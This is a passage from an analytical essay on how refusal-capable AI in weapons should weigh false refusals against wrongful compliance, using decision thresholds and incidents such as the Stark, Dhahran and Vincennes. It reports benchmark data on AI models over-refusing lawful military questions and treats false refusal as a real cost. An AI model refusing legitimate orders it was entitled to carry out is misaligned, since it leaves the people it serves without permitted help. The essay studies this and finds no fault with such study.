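# How the balance of refusal errors should differ across defensive, offensive and nuclear missions

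## The two refusal errors, the three missions and how to weigh them

In the study of autonomous weapons, refusal is a machine's capacity to decline an instruction because carrying it out would defeat some higher goal. Machines with this capacity are already common. Holland Michel, in *Autonomous Refusal in Lethal Weapons*, gives the example of a chatbot that will not explain how to make mustard gas, and expects complex weapons to refuse in a similar way. The designers of such a weapon hope it would hold its fire if ordered to destroy a target with many civilians close by. Amnesty International objects to autonomous weapons partly because they cannot refuse an illegal order, which seems to imply that a weapon able to refuse would be less objectionable.

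A machine that can refuse orders can err by refusing a good one or by carrying out a bad one. With the same sensors and software, making one error rarer makes the other more common. Somebody therefore has to decide how many errors of each kind to accept, and the answer may differ for a gun that defends a ship, a drone that attacks a building and a machine that stands between a president and a nuclear launch. The wider question of what a military AI may decline became a public dispute in February 2026, when the US Department of Defense rejected the limits that the AI company Anthropic had placed on the use of its models in fully autonomous weapons, as Human Rights Watch's *US Military's Dangerous Slide Toward Fully Autonomous Killing* (2026) recounts. Defence officials wanted the models for "any lawful use", a phrase that Opinio Juris' *The Pentagon/Anthropic Clash Over Military AI Guardrails*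 (2026) finds troubling in its own right.

### Wrongful compliance and false refusal

Wrongful compliance occurs when the system carries out an order or engagement that it should have refused. False refusal occurs when the system refuses or withholds one that was lawful and correct. Both terms describe a bad decision by a machine. Two broader terms describe outcomes, whatever their cause. A wrongful engagement is firing on something that is not a legitimate threat or target, and a missed engagement is failing to fire on a real threat or lawful target. Most of the historical evidence concerns outcomes. For example, a tired operator who shoots down an airliner commits a wrongful engagement and a jammed launcher produces a missed one, but in neither case did a machine decide whether to carry out an order.

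Slavkovik, Farrell and colleagues (2026) draw much the same line in *Towards Responsibly Non-Compliant Machines*. They exclude malfunctions and study only deliberate non-compliance, which they think is pointless unless the machine can give reasons that its user can examine. One of their examples is a robot guide dog whose blind owner tells it to go at a green light while a driver is running the red. The dog must be able to consider the command before acting on it, which many weapons cannot do. In *The Duty to Take Precautions in Hostilities, and the Disobeying of Orders*, the lawyers Grimal and Pollard (2021) observed that an anti-personnel mine "decides" to explode when a foot presses the plate hard enough, but has no means of declining.

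Researchers have so far measured both errors in language models only with written questions. *ARMOR 2025* (Johns, Jin and colleagues, 2026) put 519 multiple-choice questions on the law of war, rules of engagement and military ethics to 21 models. Every question had a lawful answer, so it counted every refusal as a false refusal. The worst model refused 1.7% of the questions. Words such as "engage" and "hostile intent" appeared to set off some of the refusals, and real orders might well set off more, because the researchers had reviewed the questions to keep violence out. For wrongful compliance, *The Law-Following AI Framework* (2025) reports experiments that gave eight models 322 prompts asking for help violating the law of war, such as advice on targeting civilians. Most of the models refused more than 90% of the time. Those models are now old, and the prompts were openly criminal, while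 the hard cases in war are orders that only look proper.

We learn little from either test about how much harm a refusal does. Johns and colleagues point out that when a model declines a question about doctrine, a human officer has to carry on without its help. The harm is more direct when an interceptor battery refuses to fire, because the missile keeps coming. *Responsibility in Machine Age Warfare* (2026), from DKI APCSS, a US Defense Department institute in Hawaii, argues that a commander who holds fire may be accepting foreseeable and avoidable harm for the sake of moral safety, and that "restraint itself becomes ethically costly" in that case. This point also applies to machines, so any weighing of a defensive system's errors should count the sailors who die when it wrongly holds fire as well as the passengers who die when it wrongly shoots.

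### Three missions and two ways to refuse

Point defence weapons protect one ship, base or small area by destroying incoming missiles, drones or aircraft at short range. Suppose a warship's radar detects a fast object half a minute away. The ship's defences could let a missile through by holding fire, or kill the crew of a harmless aircraft by firing. Brookings' *Understanding the errors introduced by military AI applications* describes how an American Patriot battery made the second error during the 2003 invasion of Iraq, when it mistook a British Tornado jet for an incoming missile and killed both men aboard.

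An offensive strike is an attack on a target the attacker has chosen. For example, a drone might be ordered to destroy a house from which, according to intelligence, an enemy unit is about to fire rockets. A false refusal would leave the unit free to fire, while wrongful compliance would destroy a house with a family in it.

The third mission is the nuclear order. Grimal and Pollard imagine a president who authorises an attack during a war between two nuclear powers. The order reaches a submarine commander and a general in charge of other launch sites, and then all communications fail. A machine that checks the order could refuse one that is genuine and lawful, or pass on one that is forged, mistaken or illegal.

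In the strike and nuclear launch missions, a machine refuses by rejecting a specific order. Point defence seldom allows time for such orders, so the commander gives permission in advance to fire on anything that meets certain criteria, and the machine refuses by withholding fire from a particular object that seems to meet them. The Patriot uses both arrangements. According to the army manual that Brookings cites, crews may engage aircraft, helicopters and cruise missiles only in manual mode, in which a person decides whether and when to fire. They typically engage ballistic missiles and anti-radiation missiles (which home in on radars) in automatic mode, in which the weapon fires unless an operator stops it. The default if nobody intervenes is therefore to hold fire against a jet and to shoot at a ballistic missile.

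Of the two forms of refusal, rejecting an order is easier to correct than withholding fire under a standing permission, because the officer knows the order was rejected and can explain, correct or repeat it. Grimal and Pollard distinguish three ways a machine can refuse an order. In passive refusal, it reports what it has detected to the person who gave the order and allows a similar order; in active refusal, it rejects the order at once but would accept a similar one; in preventative refusal, it also blocks similar orders in future. They expect active refusal, followed by a request for clarification, to be the usual first step. These responses are of little use when impact is thirty seconds away. A system that wrongly withholds fire under a standing permission may give no sign of it until the missile hits, so its first false refusal in an engagement probably can't be corrected.

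Standing permission can also apply beyond short-range defence. A Carnegie Endowment chapter on nuclear and cyber conflict describes how President Eisenhower pre-delegated authority to use nuclear weapons, which meant authorising military action "without knowing exactly when and how it will be used". A machine under such an arrangement would have no new presidential order to examine, so it would have to judge whether the circumstances the president had in mind had come about.

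### The always/never dilemma

Nuclear planners faced the problem of two opposed errors long before anyone considered giving it to a computer program. Nuclear weapons must always work when a legitimate authority orders their use, and never work otherwise. War on the Rocks' *When the world's at stake* credits Peter Feaver, a political scientist at Duke University who wrote *Guarding the Guardians* (1992), with naming this the always/never dilemma.

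Feaver (2017), in *Use of Nuclear Weapons Authority*, his testimony to the US Senate, explained why each half is hard to give up. An enemy that believes a clever first strike could leave the arsenal unusable has a reason to strike early, while a single unintended detonation might set off an escalation that threatens civilisation. For the "never" half, engineers have built sensors that keep a warhead inert unless it undergoes the exact sequence of spin, gravity and altitude of a real flight, and coded locks, known as permissive action links, that make a stolen weapon useless. Robust communications and constant training support the "always" half. Measures for one half can harm the other. For example, giving lower commanders launch authority makes a decapitating strike pointless, but it also makes it more likely that a confused officer will launch without good cause. Arceneaux, writing on the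 same dilemma, argues that states which delegate in this way early in a crisis endanger stability. Feaver says there is "no single optimal solution", because the right balance shifts with technology and the state of the world.

The dilemma only partly matches the choice between false refusal and wrongful compliance, because "never", in Feaver's account, chiefly concerns accidents and unauthorised use. A president could issue an authentic order because of a false alarm, or one that the law forbids, and a machine that obeyed would commit wrongful compliance even though no lock had failed. Feaver asks separately whether people down the chain of command would recognise that an authenticated order is also legal, and he places his hopes in human judgement and more time to exercise it. A refusing machine would be an attempt to build some of that judgement into equipment. It would also run into what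 he calls the paradox of control: the more tightly leaders restrain subordinates, even at the risk of stopping them from doing their jobs, the more reason subordinates have to invent work-arounds that their superiors may not know about. Crews whose machine refuses too many good orders would have the same incentive to bypass it.

### Deriving the refusal threshold

Feaver's dilemma implies a balance but doesn't determine where it lies. Decision theory supplies a rule for that. Let q be the probability that the engagement is wrong, given all the information the system has about it. Let Cw be the loss from wrongful compliance and Cr the loss from false refusal, both in the same unit.

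If the system complies, it pays a price only when the engagement is wrong, so the expected cost of complying is q × Cw. If it refuses, it pays only when the engagement was right, which has probability 1 − q, so the expected cost of refusing is (1 − q) × Cr. Complying is the better choice as long as

q × Cw < (1 − q) × Cr.

Multiplying out the right-hand side gives q × Cw < Cr − q × Cr. Bringing both terms in q to the left gives q × (Cr + Cw) < Cr, and dividing by the sum of the costs leaves

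q < Cr / (Cr + Cw).

The fraction on the right is the refusal threshold: the probability of being wrong above which the system should refuse.

The same rule applies outside the military. Elkan (2001), in *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning*, set out the general principle for computer classifiers, which is to choose whatever has the lowest expected cost. *Misclassification cost-sensitive ensemble learning* (2020) gives the threshold as the cost of a false positive divided by the summed costs of a false positive and a false negative. If "positive" means "this engagement is wrong, so refuse", the two formulas are the same. In medicine, doctors treat a patient if the probability of disease exceeds 1/(1 + B/H), where B is the net benefit of treating the sick and H is the net harm of treating the healthy. *The threshold model revisited* (Djulbegovic, Hozo and colleagues, 2018) traces this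 version to the physicians Pauker and Kassirer. Replacing treatment with refusal, B with Cw and H with Cr again gives Cr/(Cr + Cw).

The medical form shows that the threshold for refusing depends only on how many times worse one error is than the other. If the errors are equally bad, the system should refuse whenever the engagement is more likely wrong than right. If wrongful compliance is nine times worse, it should refuse whenever the chance that the engagement is wrong exceeds one in ten, so it will often refuse engagements that are probably correct. Elkan regards this as the essence of the method, and banks do the same every day when they decline a large card payment that is most likely genuine.

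Each cost must be the difference between the outcome of complying and the outcome of refusing, with all outcomes measured from the same baseline. Elkan warns that it is easy to make mistakes here. Suppose a strike would save five lives. A planner who counts those lives both as a cost of refusing and as a benefit of complying doubles Cr without noticing, and the machine will comply at a higher risk of killing the wrong people than it should.

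### Four cases with invented numbers

The numbers that follow are invented, and serve only to show how the rule behaves. All the costs are in lives.

In the first of four hypothetical cases, a warship is in empty seas. An incoming missile would kill 30 of its crew, and the only thing the ship could plausibly shoot down by mistake is a light aircraft with two people aboard. In the second case, the same ship is under an airliner route, where a mistake would kill 290 people. The third case is an offensive strike on a unit that will kill 20 people if nobody stops it. There is a 75% chance of striking the unit later, before it does any harm, so a false refusal would lead to 5 deaths on average, while a wrongful strike would kill 45 people. The fourth case is a nuclear order, where a false refusal would lead to 100,000 deaths and a wrongful launch would kill 10 million people.

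| Case | Cr | Cw | Refusal threshold | Expected deaths at q = 0.2: comply / refuse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (a) Ship, empty seas | 30 | 2 | 0.94 | 0.4 / 24 |
| (b) Same ship, airliner route | 30 | 290 | 0.09 | 58 / 24 |
| (c) Offensive strike, likely second chance | 5 | 45 | 0.10 | 9 / 4 |
| (d) Nuclear order | 100,000 | 10,000,000 | 0.01 | 2,000,000 / 80,000 |

The last column assumes that every system faces a one-in-five chance that the engagement is wrong. At that level, the ship in empty seas should fire and the other three systems should refuse. If the chance falls to one in twenty, the ship under the airliner route and the drone should also go ahead. Only the nuclear order should still be refused, because one in twenty is above its threshold.

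Cases (b) and (c) have almost equal thresholds, although (b) is a defensive mission that allows seconds for the decision and (c) is an offensive one that allows perhaps hours. The thresholds are close because a wrongful engagement does a little over nine times as much harm as a false refusal in (b), and exactly nine times as much in (c). Cases (a) and (b) involve the same ship with the same weapons on the same mission, but the threshold falls to a tenth when the ship moves under an air route. (Air traffic also makes it more likely that any given object on the radar is harmless, which raises q.) So the type of mission does not fix the threshold by itself, and is at best a clue to how much harm each error would do. If case (c) offered no second chance, so that a refusal meant the full 20 lives lost, its threshold would rise from 0.10 to 0.31. Even the nuclear figure is less solid than it looks.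 Somebody who thought that failing to answer an attack would lead to a million deaths instead of 100,000, because deterrence would collapse, would arrive at 0.09, the same as in case (b).

The same thing happens in medicine within a single diagnosis. *From Confidence Scores to Decision Consequences* (2026) applies the rule to software that looks for atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat that can lead to strokes. As the assumed probability of a stroke rises from 2.5% to 5.5%, the threshold for treating the result as positive drops from 0.38 to 0.22. The threshold must therefore change with the situation. *Misclassification cost-sensitive ensemble learning* allows a separate threshold for every record a classifier examines, and a weapon would need something similar, because a threshold that suited a test range in mid-ocean would be dangerous near an airport.

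### Where the rule gives out

The rule offers two options, but there is often a third, which is to look again. *The threshold approach to clinical decision making* (Pauker and Kassirer, *New England Journal of Medicine*, 1980) extends their earlier single threshold to two, between which the doctor should test before deciding. Both thresholds depend on the reliability and risks of the test and the benefits and risks of the treatment. If the ship under the airliner route could make a radio call that settled the matter beyond doubt but took long enough to lose a tenth of the chance of stopping a real missile, equivalent to 3 lives, it should fire at once only if q is below about 0.01. At any higher q it should call first rather than refuse outright. Real checks can be wrong, and when time is very short there may be no check to make, but whether the system has time to look again may still matter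 more than the exact threshold.

Some losses can't be counted in lives. If the ship in case (a) had no crew, a false refusal would kill nobody, the threshold would fall to zero, and the ship would have to be left to sink whenever there was any chance that the missile was a light aircraft. Larry Lewis of the Center for Naval Analyses, quoted by Brookings, goes a good way towards accepting this. He argues that uncrewed systems can use "tactical patience" and should run more risk of being destroyed if that spares civilians and friendly forces. But no navy would give up a billion-dollar ship, and perhaps the battle with it, to avoid a one in ten thousand chance of hitting somebody, so the calculation must also weigh money and military position against lives at some rate of exchange. That rate is a value judgement that the formula cannot supply, and so is the weight of one life against another.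 Djulbegovic and colleagues let the patient supply such a weight, a number for how much worse or better the harms of treatment are than those of the disease. A state that counted each of its own sailors double would raise the threshold in case (b) from 0.09 to 0.17.

Some objections to refusal do not look like costs at all. Holland Michel argues that a person whose weapon prevents a violation has not complied with the law, since compliance requires the capacity to follow the law or break it on purpose. On this view, the better the refusal mechanism, the less agency the user retains, even if the machine never makes an error. I think the argument is too strong as an objection to refusal in general, since a commander who decides to field such a weapon has already exercised a good deal of agency, but it identifies something that Cw and Cr leave out.

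Legal duties set a different kind of limit, because they cannot be traded against other harms. In Grimal and Pollard's scheme, a machine first authenticates the order and then checks whether the target is a legitimate military one, whether the attack is proportionate, meaning that the expected civilian harm is not excessive in relation to the military advantage, and whether the attacker has taken all practicable precautions. If any of these three conditions is not met, the machine refuses, however much harm the refusal causes. Case (a) shows why these checks have to come before the cost rule. With a threshold of 0.94, the ship may fire on an aircraft that has a 90% chance of being harmless, because two strangers weigh so little against thirty sailors. A commander who reasoned like that could hardly claim to have verified the target. The law therefore sets a ceiling on the threshold, and the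 cost rule can make a machine more cautious than the law demands but never less.

It is harder to decide who may overrule a machine's refusal. Slavkovik and colleagues would let a user override a refusal to break the law if the user understands the violation and accepts liability for it, but not if the override endangers bystanders. That rule may be adequate for a taxi asked to make an illegal U-turn. But soldiers have a duty to disobey manifestly unlawful orders, and Grimal and Pollard extend that duty to machines, so in war an officer's willingness to accept liability cannot settle whether an override is allowed.

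Lastly, the rule takes q as given, but q is an estimate. *To do or not to do* (2021) says the threshold requires calibrated probabilities: of the engagements that a system rates as 10% likely to be wrong, about one in ten should turn out wrong. Many classifiers produce scores that rank cases correctly but are useless as probabilities. Elkan mentions one common type whose estimates are close to 0 or 1 far more often than they should be. For the ship in empty seas this hardly matters, because q could be off by half and the answer would usually be the same. For a nuclear order the system must tell a 0.5% chance of error from a 2% chance, and there is almost nothing to calibrate it against. *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability*, an essay in the *Texas National Security Review*, says developers would have to train early-warning software on simulated attacks, for lack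 of real ones. The analyst Paul Scharre told Breaking Defense (2025) that AI cannot adapt to novelty at all and that a nuclear crisis is where we should expect it to fail. His general claim is dated, but the worry that a system with an excellent peacetime record could go wrong in its first real crisis does not depend on it. SIPRI's *Pragmatic approaches to governance at the AI–nuclear nexus* (2025) sees a risk of both false positives and false negatives.

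The rule can account for doubt about q, since expected cost depends only on q's average value. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a system estimates a one in a thousand chance that a launch order is wrong. But there is also a one in fifty chance that its warning data are corrupt, in which case the order is as likely to be wrong as right. The average is then about 0.011, which is far below the threshold for the ship under the airliner route and just above the threshold for the nuclear order.

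## Point defence: what a missed intercept costs and why these systems fire by default

A real engagement takes six steps, whereas the ship in the invented cases made its choice in a single moment. First, the radar detects an object. Software or an operator then classifies it as an aircraft, a ballistic missile, a bird or a patch of weather, and identifies it as friendly, unknown or hostile. IFF (identification friend or foe), a coded radio query that a friendly aircraft's transponder should answer, helps with identification. Fourth, the crew or the machine decides whether the object is a valid target under the rules of engagement. The last two steps are firing and checking whether a second shot is necessary.

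Hawley, who worked on the Patriot for decades as a US Army psychologist, describes this cycle for that system in *Patriot Wars* (2017). The radar detects and classifies, and people are supposed to supply the outside information and sense of context it lacks. An error in an early step carries through to the later ones, so if an operator dismisses a drone as a bird, nobody goes on to decide whether to shoot at it.

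### How many seconds a check may take

A sea-skimming missile flies a few metres above the water, so the curve of the Earth hides it until it is close. A radar can first detect it at about 4.12 × (√a + √m) kilometres, where a is the height of the antenna and m the height of the missile, both in metres. With the antenna at 20 metres and the missile at 5, that distance is 28 km. The Exocet missile that hit the frigate USS Stark in 1987 covered 22.5 nautical miles in about two minutes, according to the U.S. Naval Institute, so it flew at somewhat over 300 metres per second. At 300 metres per second, a ship has 93 seconds between detection and impact, and a supersonic missile three times as fast reduces that to 31 seconds.

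Ballistic missiles arrive from high above, so the horizon matters much less. Iraq's Scuds flew at about 3,750 miles per hour, or 1,680 metres per second, according to *Patriot Missile Defense* (1992), a report by the GAO, the US Congress's audit office. If a radar detected one 100 km away, its crew would have about a minute before it arrived.

Only part of this time is available to check whether the target is the right one. These estimates assume that tracking, classification and launcher preparation take 15 seconds, an interceptor averages 1,000 metres per second, and assessing a shot takes 5 seconds. They also assume that the interceptor must meet a sea-skimmer at least 3 km from the ship and a Scud at least 15 km from the battery. The slower sea-skimmer crosses the 3 km line after 83 seconds, so the interceptor must launch by second 80. After the 15 seconds of preparation, that leaves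 65 seconds for a check, or 55 when leaving time for a second shot if the first misses.

| | Subsonic sea-skimmer | Supersonic sea-skimmer | Scud |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distance at detection | 28 km | 28 km | 100 km |
| Time to impact | 93 s | 31 s | 60 s |
| Longest check, with one shot | 65 s | 10 s | 21 s |
| Longest check, keeping a second shot | 55 s | none | none |

The exact figures depend on the assumptions, but a faster target always reduces the defender's options as well as the time available. To see the result of a first shot at the Scud and still have time to fire again, the crew would have to launch the first interceptor 18 seconds before the radar detected anything. A defender who cannot check the result between shots may have to launch two interceptors at once, which uses more ammunition. Propeller drones are slow enough to give a crew several minutes, if the radar detects them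 at all.

### When silence counts as consent

*AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024) compares the Patriot's settings with those of Aegis, the radar and missile system on many US warships. Besides its automatic mode, the Patriot has a semi-automatic one, in which software identifies and ranks the threats but the crew must order each shot. Aegis has close equivalents of both, called Auto-Special and Auto SM, and further settings that automate identification or clear false tracks from the screen. Phalanx, a radar-guided Gatling gun that is a ship's last line of defence, has an automatic mode, in which it finds, tracks and shoots at incoming missiles by itself, and a stand-by mode, in which it does not fire.

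In automatic mode, the system fires unless the operator stops it, even if he is undecided or looking at another screen, whereas in semi-automatic mode it holds fire until he tells it to shoot. The choice of mode therefore determines which error follows when operators are slow or inattentive, as they often are. Hawley quotes the general who commanded the Army's air defence centre on the difficulty of keeping a crew alert through "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic".

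The Army at first told Patriot crews to leave the system's automatic mode off. According to Hawley, the mode came from Safeguard, a 1970s system meant to meet the first salvo of a nuclear war at the edge of space, whereas the Patriot works at lower altitudes, among more clutter and more aircraft. But the Scuds of 1991 were too fast for a person to manage each engagement, and by 2002, Kahn and colleagues report, Army guidance had made automatic engagement the default. The next year, Patriots shot down friendly aircraft. Hawley still accepts a high degree of automation against a saturation attack, in which so many missiles arrive together that operators cannot keep up. US policy on autonomous weapons also exempts local defence against such attacks from some of its review.

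The argument for firing by default rests on short warning time and on the fact that very few harmless objects fly like a ballistic missile. An airliner cannot reach Mach 5, so if the classification is right, q (the probability that the engagement is wrong) is tiny. The argument is much weaker for a slow object at medium altitude, which could be many things.

Even with the automatic mode switched off, a crew can fire by default if it treats an aircraft's failure to reply as a sign that it is hostile. Kahn and colleagues quote a 1991 Navy training manual that warned that IFF equipment might well be faulty and advised sending aircraft to look at an unknown contact. But if time was short and no correct reply came, the manual said, "we must assume that the contact is an enemy".

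### Where a refusing AI would fit

The natural place for a refusal check is between identification and firing. The AI would estimate q from the track, the IFF result and any outside information, such as airline schedules, then allow or withhold the shot. The designer must decide what happens if the check has not finished when time runs out, which is after 10 seconds for the supersonic missile in the table. If the system fires by default, the AI can only veto, and any check that runs late leads to a shot. If it holds by default, a slow computer or a lost data link can cause a false refusal.

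Patriot operators can abort an interceptor in flight, which is impossible with rounds from a gun such as Phalanx. An AI able to abort interceptors could keep checking the target after launch, for another 3 seconds against the sea-skimmers and 15 against the Scud. A late refusal would then waste one interceptor, a small loss compared with shooting down an aircraft full of people.

Even an accurate check fails to protect the defended side if it takes too long. After the second friendly-fire shootdown of 2003, the Air Force had to specifically authorise every Patriot shot. Hawley observes that a ballistic missile often arrives too soon for that, and that the rule effectively removed the Patriot from combat.

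### Misses from hesitation and misidentification

These systems have an automatic mode because time is short, but lack of time does not explain the best-known misses. On the evening of 17 May 1987, an Iraqi fighter approached the Stark, which was patrolling the Persian Gulf during the Iran–Iraq war. The formal investigation, which the U.S. Navy (2018) later released, gives a minute-by-minute timeline. The ship's radar picked up the fighter at 20:58. At 21:03, with the aircraft 43 nautical miles away, a radar operator asked to send it the standard warning, and the officer in charge of the ship's defence answered "No, wait". The pilot turned towards the ship at 21:05, but nobody noticed. He launched his first missile at 21:07 and his second a minute later, while the crew was sending its first radio challenge. Both missiles hit at about 21:09, and the ship never fired a weapon. The attack killed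 37 sailors and wounded 21, by the Navy's count in Crane (2019), *Remembering the attack on the USS Stark*.

The officer, Lieutenant Basil Moncrief, had assumed the fighter would fly past, and he had some reason to. The U.S. Naval Institute counts 330 Iraqi missions of this type in the preceding nine months, which had hit 40 ships, none of them American warships. Iraq was almost an ally, and commanders did not want a nervous crew to shoot down one of its pilots. On that record alone, q was above 0.99 for an Iraqi aircraft that had just come into view. Weighing 37 sailors against one pilot gives a refusal threshold of 37/38, or about 0.97. Because q was above that threshold, holding fire was correct at first, even by a calculation that gives the pilot's life so little weight.

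Refusing to send the warning was not justified, since sending it would have done no harm and might have settled the question. Moncrief should also have lowered q a good deal when the fighter's radar locked on to the ship at 21:02, and again when the fighter turned three minutes later. Three days earlier, the crew of the destroyer USS Coontz had handled a similar approach better. They challenged the pilot by radio at 39 miles, turned the ship to bring its weapons to bear, put a missile on the launcher and armed the chaff (clouds of metal strips that confuse a missile's radar). These steps reduced the risk of both errors without firing, and the pilot never turned towards the ship.

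Unlike the aircraft, the Exocets had no pilot to kill, so once they were in the air Phalanx could have fired at them with almost no risk of a wrongful engagement. But the crew had left it on stand-by. Automatic mode might not have saved the ship, because the gun had intermittently failed one of its tests and the missiles came in near the edge of its field of fire. The case still suggests that a single default for the whole ship is too crude, since a ship can reasonably be slow to shoot at an aircraft and quick to shoot at what the aircraft launches.

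An AI able to refuse would not have left its post, as one of the Stark's weapon operators had. But it might well have made Moncrief's main error. A system trained on nine months of Iraqi flights would have learned that they were no danger to American ships, and somebody would have had to teach it how much a radar lock should change that estimate. People also learn from what happens to those who miss. The Los Angeles Times' *Attack on Stark Ends 2 Careers* reported that the Stark's captain and Moncrief were both reprimanded and had to leave the Navy. New firing rules followed, and the crew of the USS Vincennes was operating under them a year later.

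When a drone hit Tower 22, a small American base in Jordan, on 28 January 2024, killing three soldiers and injuring more than 70, the defenders never got as far as deciding whether to fire, according to an Army investigation obtained by The Washington Post (2025). An intelligence warning had arrived about 90 minutes earlier. At 5:31 in the morning an unknown object appeared on the radar, but the night crew were using their surveillance camera to follow an American drone as it came in to land. The explosion came four minutes later. Crew members told investigators that they had seen only two objects, which they took for birds or thought too distant to matter. Early accounts, such as Flying's *Report Cites Drone Mix-Up in Attack That Killed 3 Soldiers*, had suggested that the defenders confused the attacker with the returning drone. The investigators put more weight on distraction, exhaustion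 and poor training, and on a crew who "did not feel fully empowered to make important decisions" without an officer in charge.

The problem of authority at Tower 22 would also affect an AI, though fatigue at the end of a twelve-hour shift would not. An AI that may act only after a person confirms the threat will fail in the same way if that person is unsure whether he is allowed to confirm it.

The closest match to a false refusal comes from Israel. A drone launched by the Houthis, the armed group that controls much of Yemen, hit a residential building in the town of Yavne. i24NEWS reported that the air force had held fire partly because it suspected the object was a civilian aircraft. That judgement was wrong, but it could still have been reasonable. If such a drone kills one person on average and a light aircraft carries two, the refusal threshold is a one-third chance that the object is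 civilian. A 40% chance is therefore enough to justify holding fire, even though the decision will look like a blunder in the other 60% of cases, when the object is a drone.

The drone that killed a man in Tel Aviv in July 2024 is a plainer case of misidentification. The air force tracked it for at least six minutes, according to The Times of Israel's *IDF yet to explain why extended-range drone wasn't engaged* (2024). Lappin and Binnie's *IAF says human error responsible for lethal UAV attack* explains that operators had to interpret the radar data without automatic classification, and that one of them took the drone for something harmless. It came from the west, as most civilian aircraft do, though much lower than an airliner would fly, while a second threat was approaching from the east. The military then doubled the number of radar operators so that two people would check each track (The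 Jerusalem Post, *IDF reveals full story of how Houthi drone struck Tel Aviv*), which helps only if the second person doesn't make the same mistake.

In both Israeli cases, the decision not to treat the drone as hostile also kept the sirens silent, though it didn't have to. Sending people to a shelter for no reason does far less harm than shooting down a civilian aircraft, so an alarm should have a much higher refusal threshold than a missile. An AI that refuses to fire at a doubtful object could still warn everybody underneath it, which would make its false refusals less deadly. At Tower 22, four minutes would have been enough for many of the soldiers to take cover. But alarms that sound too often may get switched off. One of the Stark's operators had turned off the audible missile warning because, he said, it went off too easily and distracted him.

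### Misses from faults

On 25 February 1991, a Scud hit a barracks at Dhahran in Saudi Arabia and killed 28 soldiers, in the deadliest missile strike on American troops in the Gulf War. The Patriot battery that should have stopped it never engaged, but the cause was not hesitation or misjudgement by the crew.

GAO traced the failure to the battery's clock. The computer counted time in tenths of a second and converted the count into seconds. One tenth has no exact binary form, and the computer's 24-bit registers cut it short by roughly a ten-millionth of a second. After the computer had run continuously for 100 hours, or 3.6 million tenths of a second, the error had grown to 0.34 seconds. The software used the time to predict the area where a missile would be at the next radar pulse, called the range gate, and ignored everything outside it. By then the range gate was 687 metres out, so the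 software ignored the Scud. The same would have happened after any run longer than about 20 hours.

The Army knew about the problem. Israeli crews had recorded their Patriots' performance and reported on 11 February that accuracy fell after eight hours of running. American commanders had declined to use the same recorders because they feared the devices might shut the system down. Engineers wrote a correction within days, and a message to users warned against "very long run times" without saying how long that was. Restarting the system, which took up to 90 seconds, would have cleared the error. In *Machine Failing*, Ding blames the distance between the engineers, who could not imagine anybody running a Patriot for so long, and the crews who did. According to Army documents described by The Seattle Times (1991), the corrected software reached Saudi Arabia on 24 February. It reached Dhahran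 on the 26th, the day after the strike.

No refusal threshold would have changed the outcome at Dhahran, because the software never weighed one error against the other, so the failure is not evidence against cautious machines. But the crew would find it hard to tell such a fault from a refusal, since the launcher doesn't fire in either case. An AI that can refuse should therefore announce each refusal and record its reasons, so that its operators know whether to overrule it or restart it.

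Another miss of this kind occurred in the 2026 war with Iran, when an Iranian drone hit a command post at Port Shuaiba in Kuwait on 1 March and killed six American soldiers. ABC News' *Iranian drone that killed 6 soldiers in Kuwait evaded US defenses* (2026) identifies it as a jet-powered Shahed. Associated Press' *Army made 'every effort' to prevent deaths from Iranian drone in Kuwait* (2026) reports from the Army's review that neither radar nor any other sensor detected the drone. The loudspeakers had given the all-clear about 20 minutes before. The Army maintains that its bases in Kuwait had layered defences, but a soldier from the post told CBS News that the post's defence against drones amounted to "none". In either case, an AI could not have refused to fire at the drone, because no sensor had detected it.

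### Other layers, large salvos and scarce interceptors

The harm from holding fire depends on what else can stop the missile. Suppose a ship has three layers of defence, each of which stops 70% of the missiles that reach it, and a hit kills 30 people. If all three layers fire, 2.7% of missiles get through. If the outermost layer holds fire, 9% do, which adds 1.9 expected deaths. If the innermost layer holds fire against a missile that has passed the other two, a hit is certain, which adds 21. Firing by mistake at a light aircraft with two people aboard adds 1.4, since that shot also has a 70% chance of hitting. The refusal threshold, meaning the probability that the target is the aircraft above which holding fire leads to fewer expected deaths, is therefore a little under 0.6 for the outer layer and 0.94 for the inner one. The outer layer can hold fire on less doubt because the later layers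 may still stop the missile.

This arithmetic assumes that the layers fail independently, but on the Stark they did not. The ship had missiles, a 76 mm gun, Phalanx, machine guns and chaff, and used none of them because the officer directing them all believed the fighter was harmless. If one AI supplied the identification for every layer, mistaking a threat for a harmless aircraft would likewise keep all of them from being used.

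In a large salvo, a needless shot can use up an interceptor that would have saved lives later. Suppose that a battery has fewer interceptors than the enemy has missiles, and that each interceptor it keeps will save 3.5 lives on average later in the attack. A new object is either a missile that would kill ten people or, with probability q, an empty decoy. An interceptor stops a real missile 70% of the time, so firing saves 7 × (1 − q) lives on average and gives up 3.5. The battery should therefore hold fire if q exceeds one half. If it had plenty of interceptors, it should fire whatever the value of q, because shooting a decoy harms nobody. A battery that is short of interceptors should also let a real missile go if it is heading for empty ground. That refusal would be correct, although an observer who counted only intercepts would record it as a miss.

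Defences against drones have been scarce as well. Four months before the attack on Tower 22, the Army command for the Middle East turned down the base's request for a system to shoot down drones, because only one was available and troops in the United States needed it for training. That left the base with electronic jammers. US Senator Baldwin (2026) cited press reports that Port Shuaiba had gone without extra counter-drone systems for lack of supply, but the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, denied that anyone had refused such a request. When a base has only one layer of defence, that layer is also its last, so a false refusal there does as much harm as one at a ship's last gun.

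## USS Vincennes, 1988: how a warship came to shoot down an airliner

On 3 July 1988, less than fourteen months after the crew of the Stark failed to fire at an attacker, another American warship in the Persian Gulf, the cruiser USS Vincennes, shot down Iran Air Flight 655. The airliner was flying from Bandar Abbas in Iran to Dubai, and all 290 people aboard died. The ship's Aegis system recorded on tape what the radar measured and which buttons most of the operators pressed. Rear Admiral William Fogarty used the tapes to reconstruct the engagement almost second by second in the U.S. Department of Defense's *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight* (1988), usually called the Fogarty report.

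### Seven minutes

Iranian speedboats had fired towards the Vincennes's helicopter that morning, and at 06:43 GMT the cruiser and a frigate, USS Elmer Montgomery, opened fire on the boats. Flight 655 took off at 06:47, 27 minutes late, from an airport that airliners shared with military aircraft. The cruiser's radar picked it up straight away, 47 nautical miles off. An operator labelled it "unknown assumed enemy", as a standing order required for every aircraft coming out of Iran.

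A sailor checked the airline timetable and found no match. In *The Fog of War*, Cox (2018), the director of the Navy's history office, attributes this to the dim light, a change of time zone and the flight's late departure.

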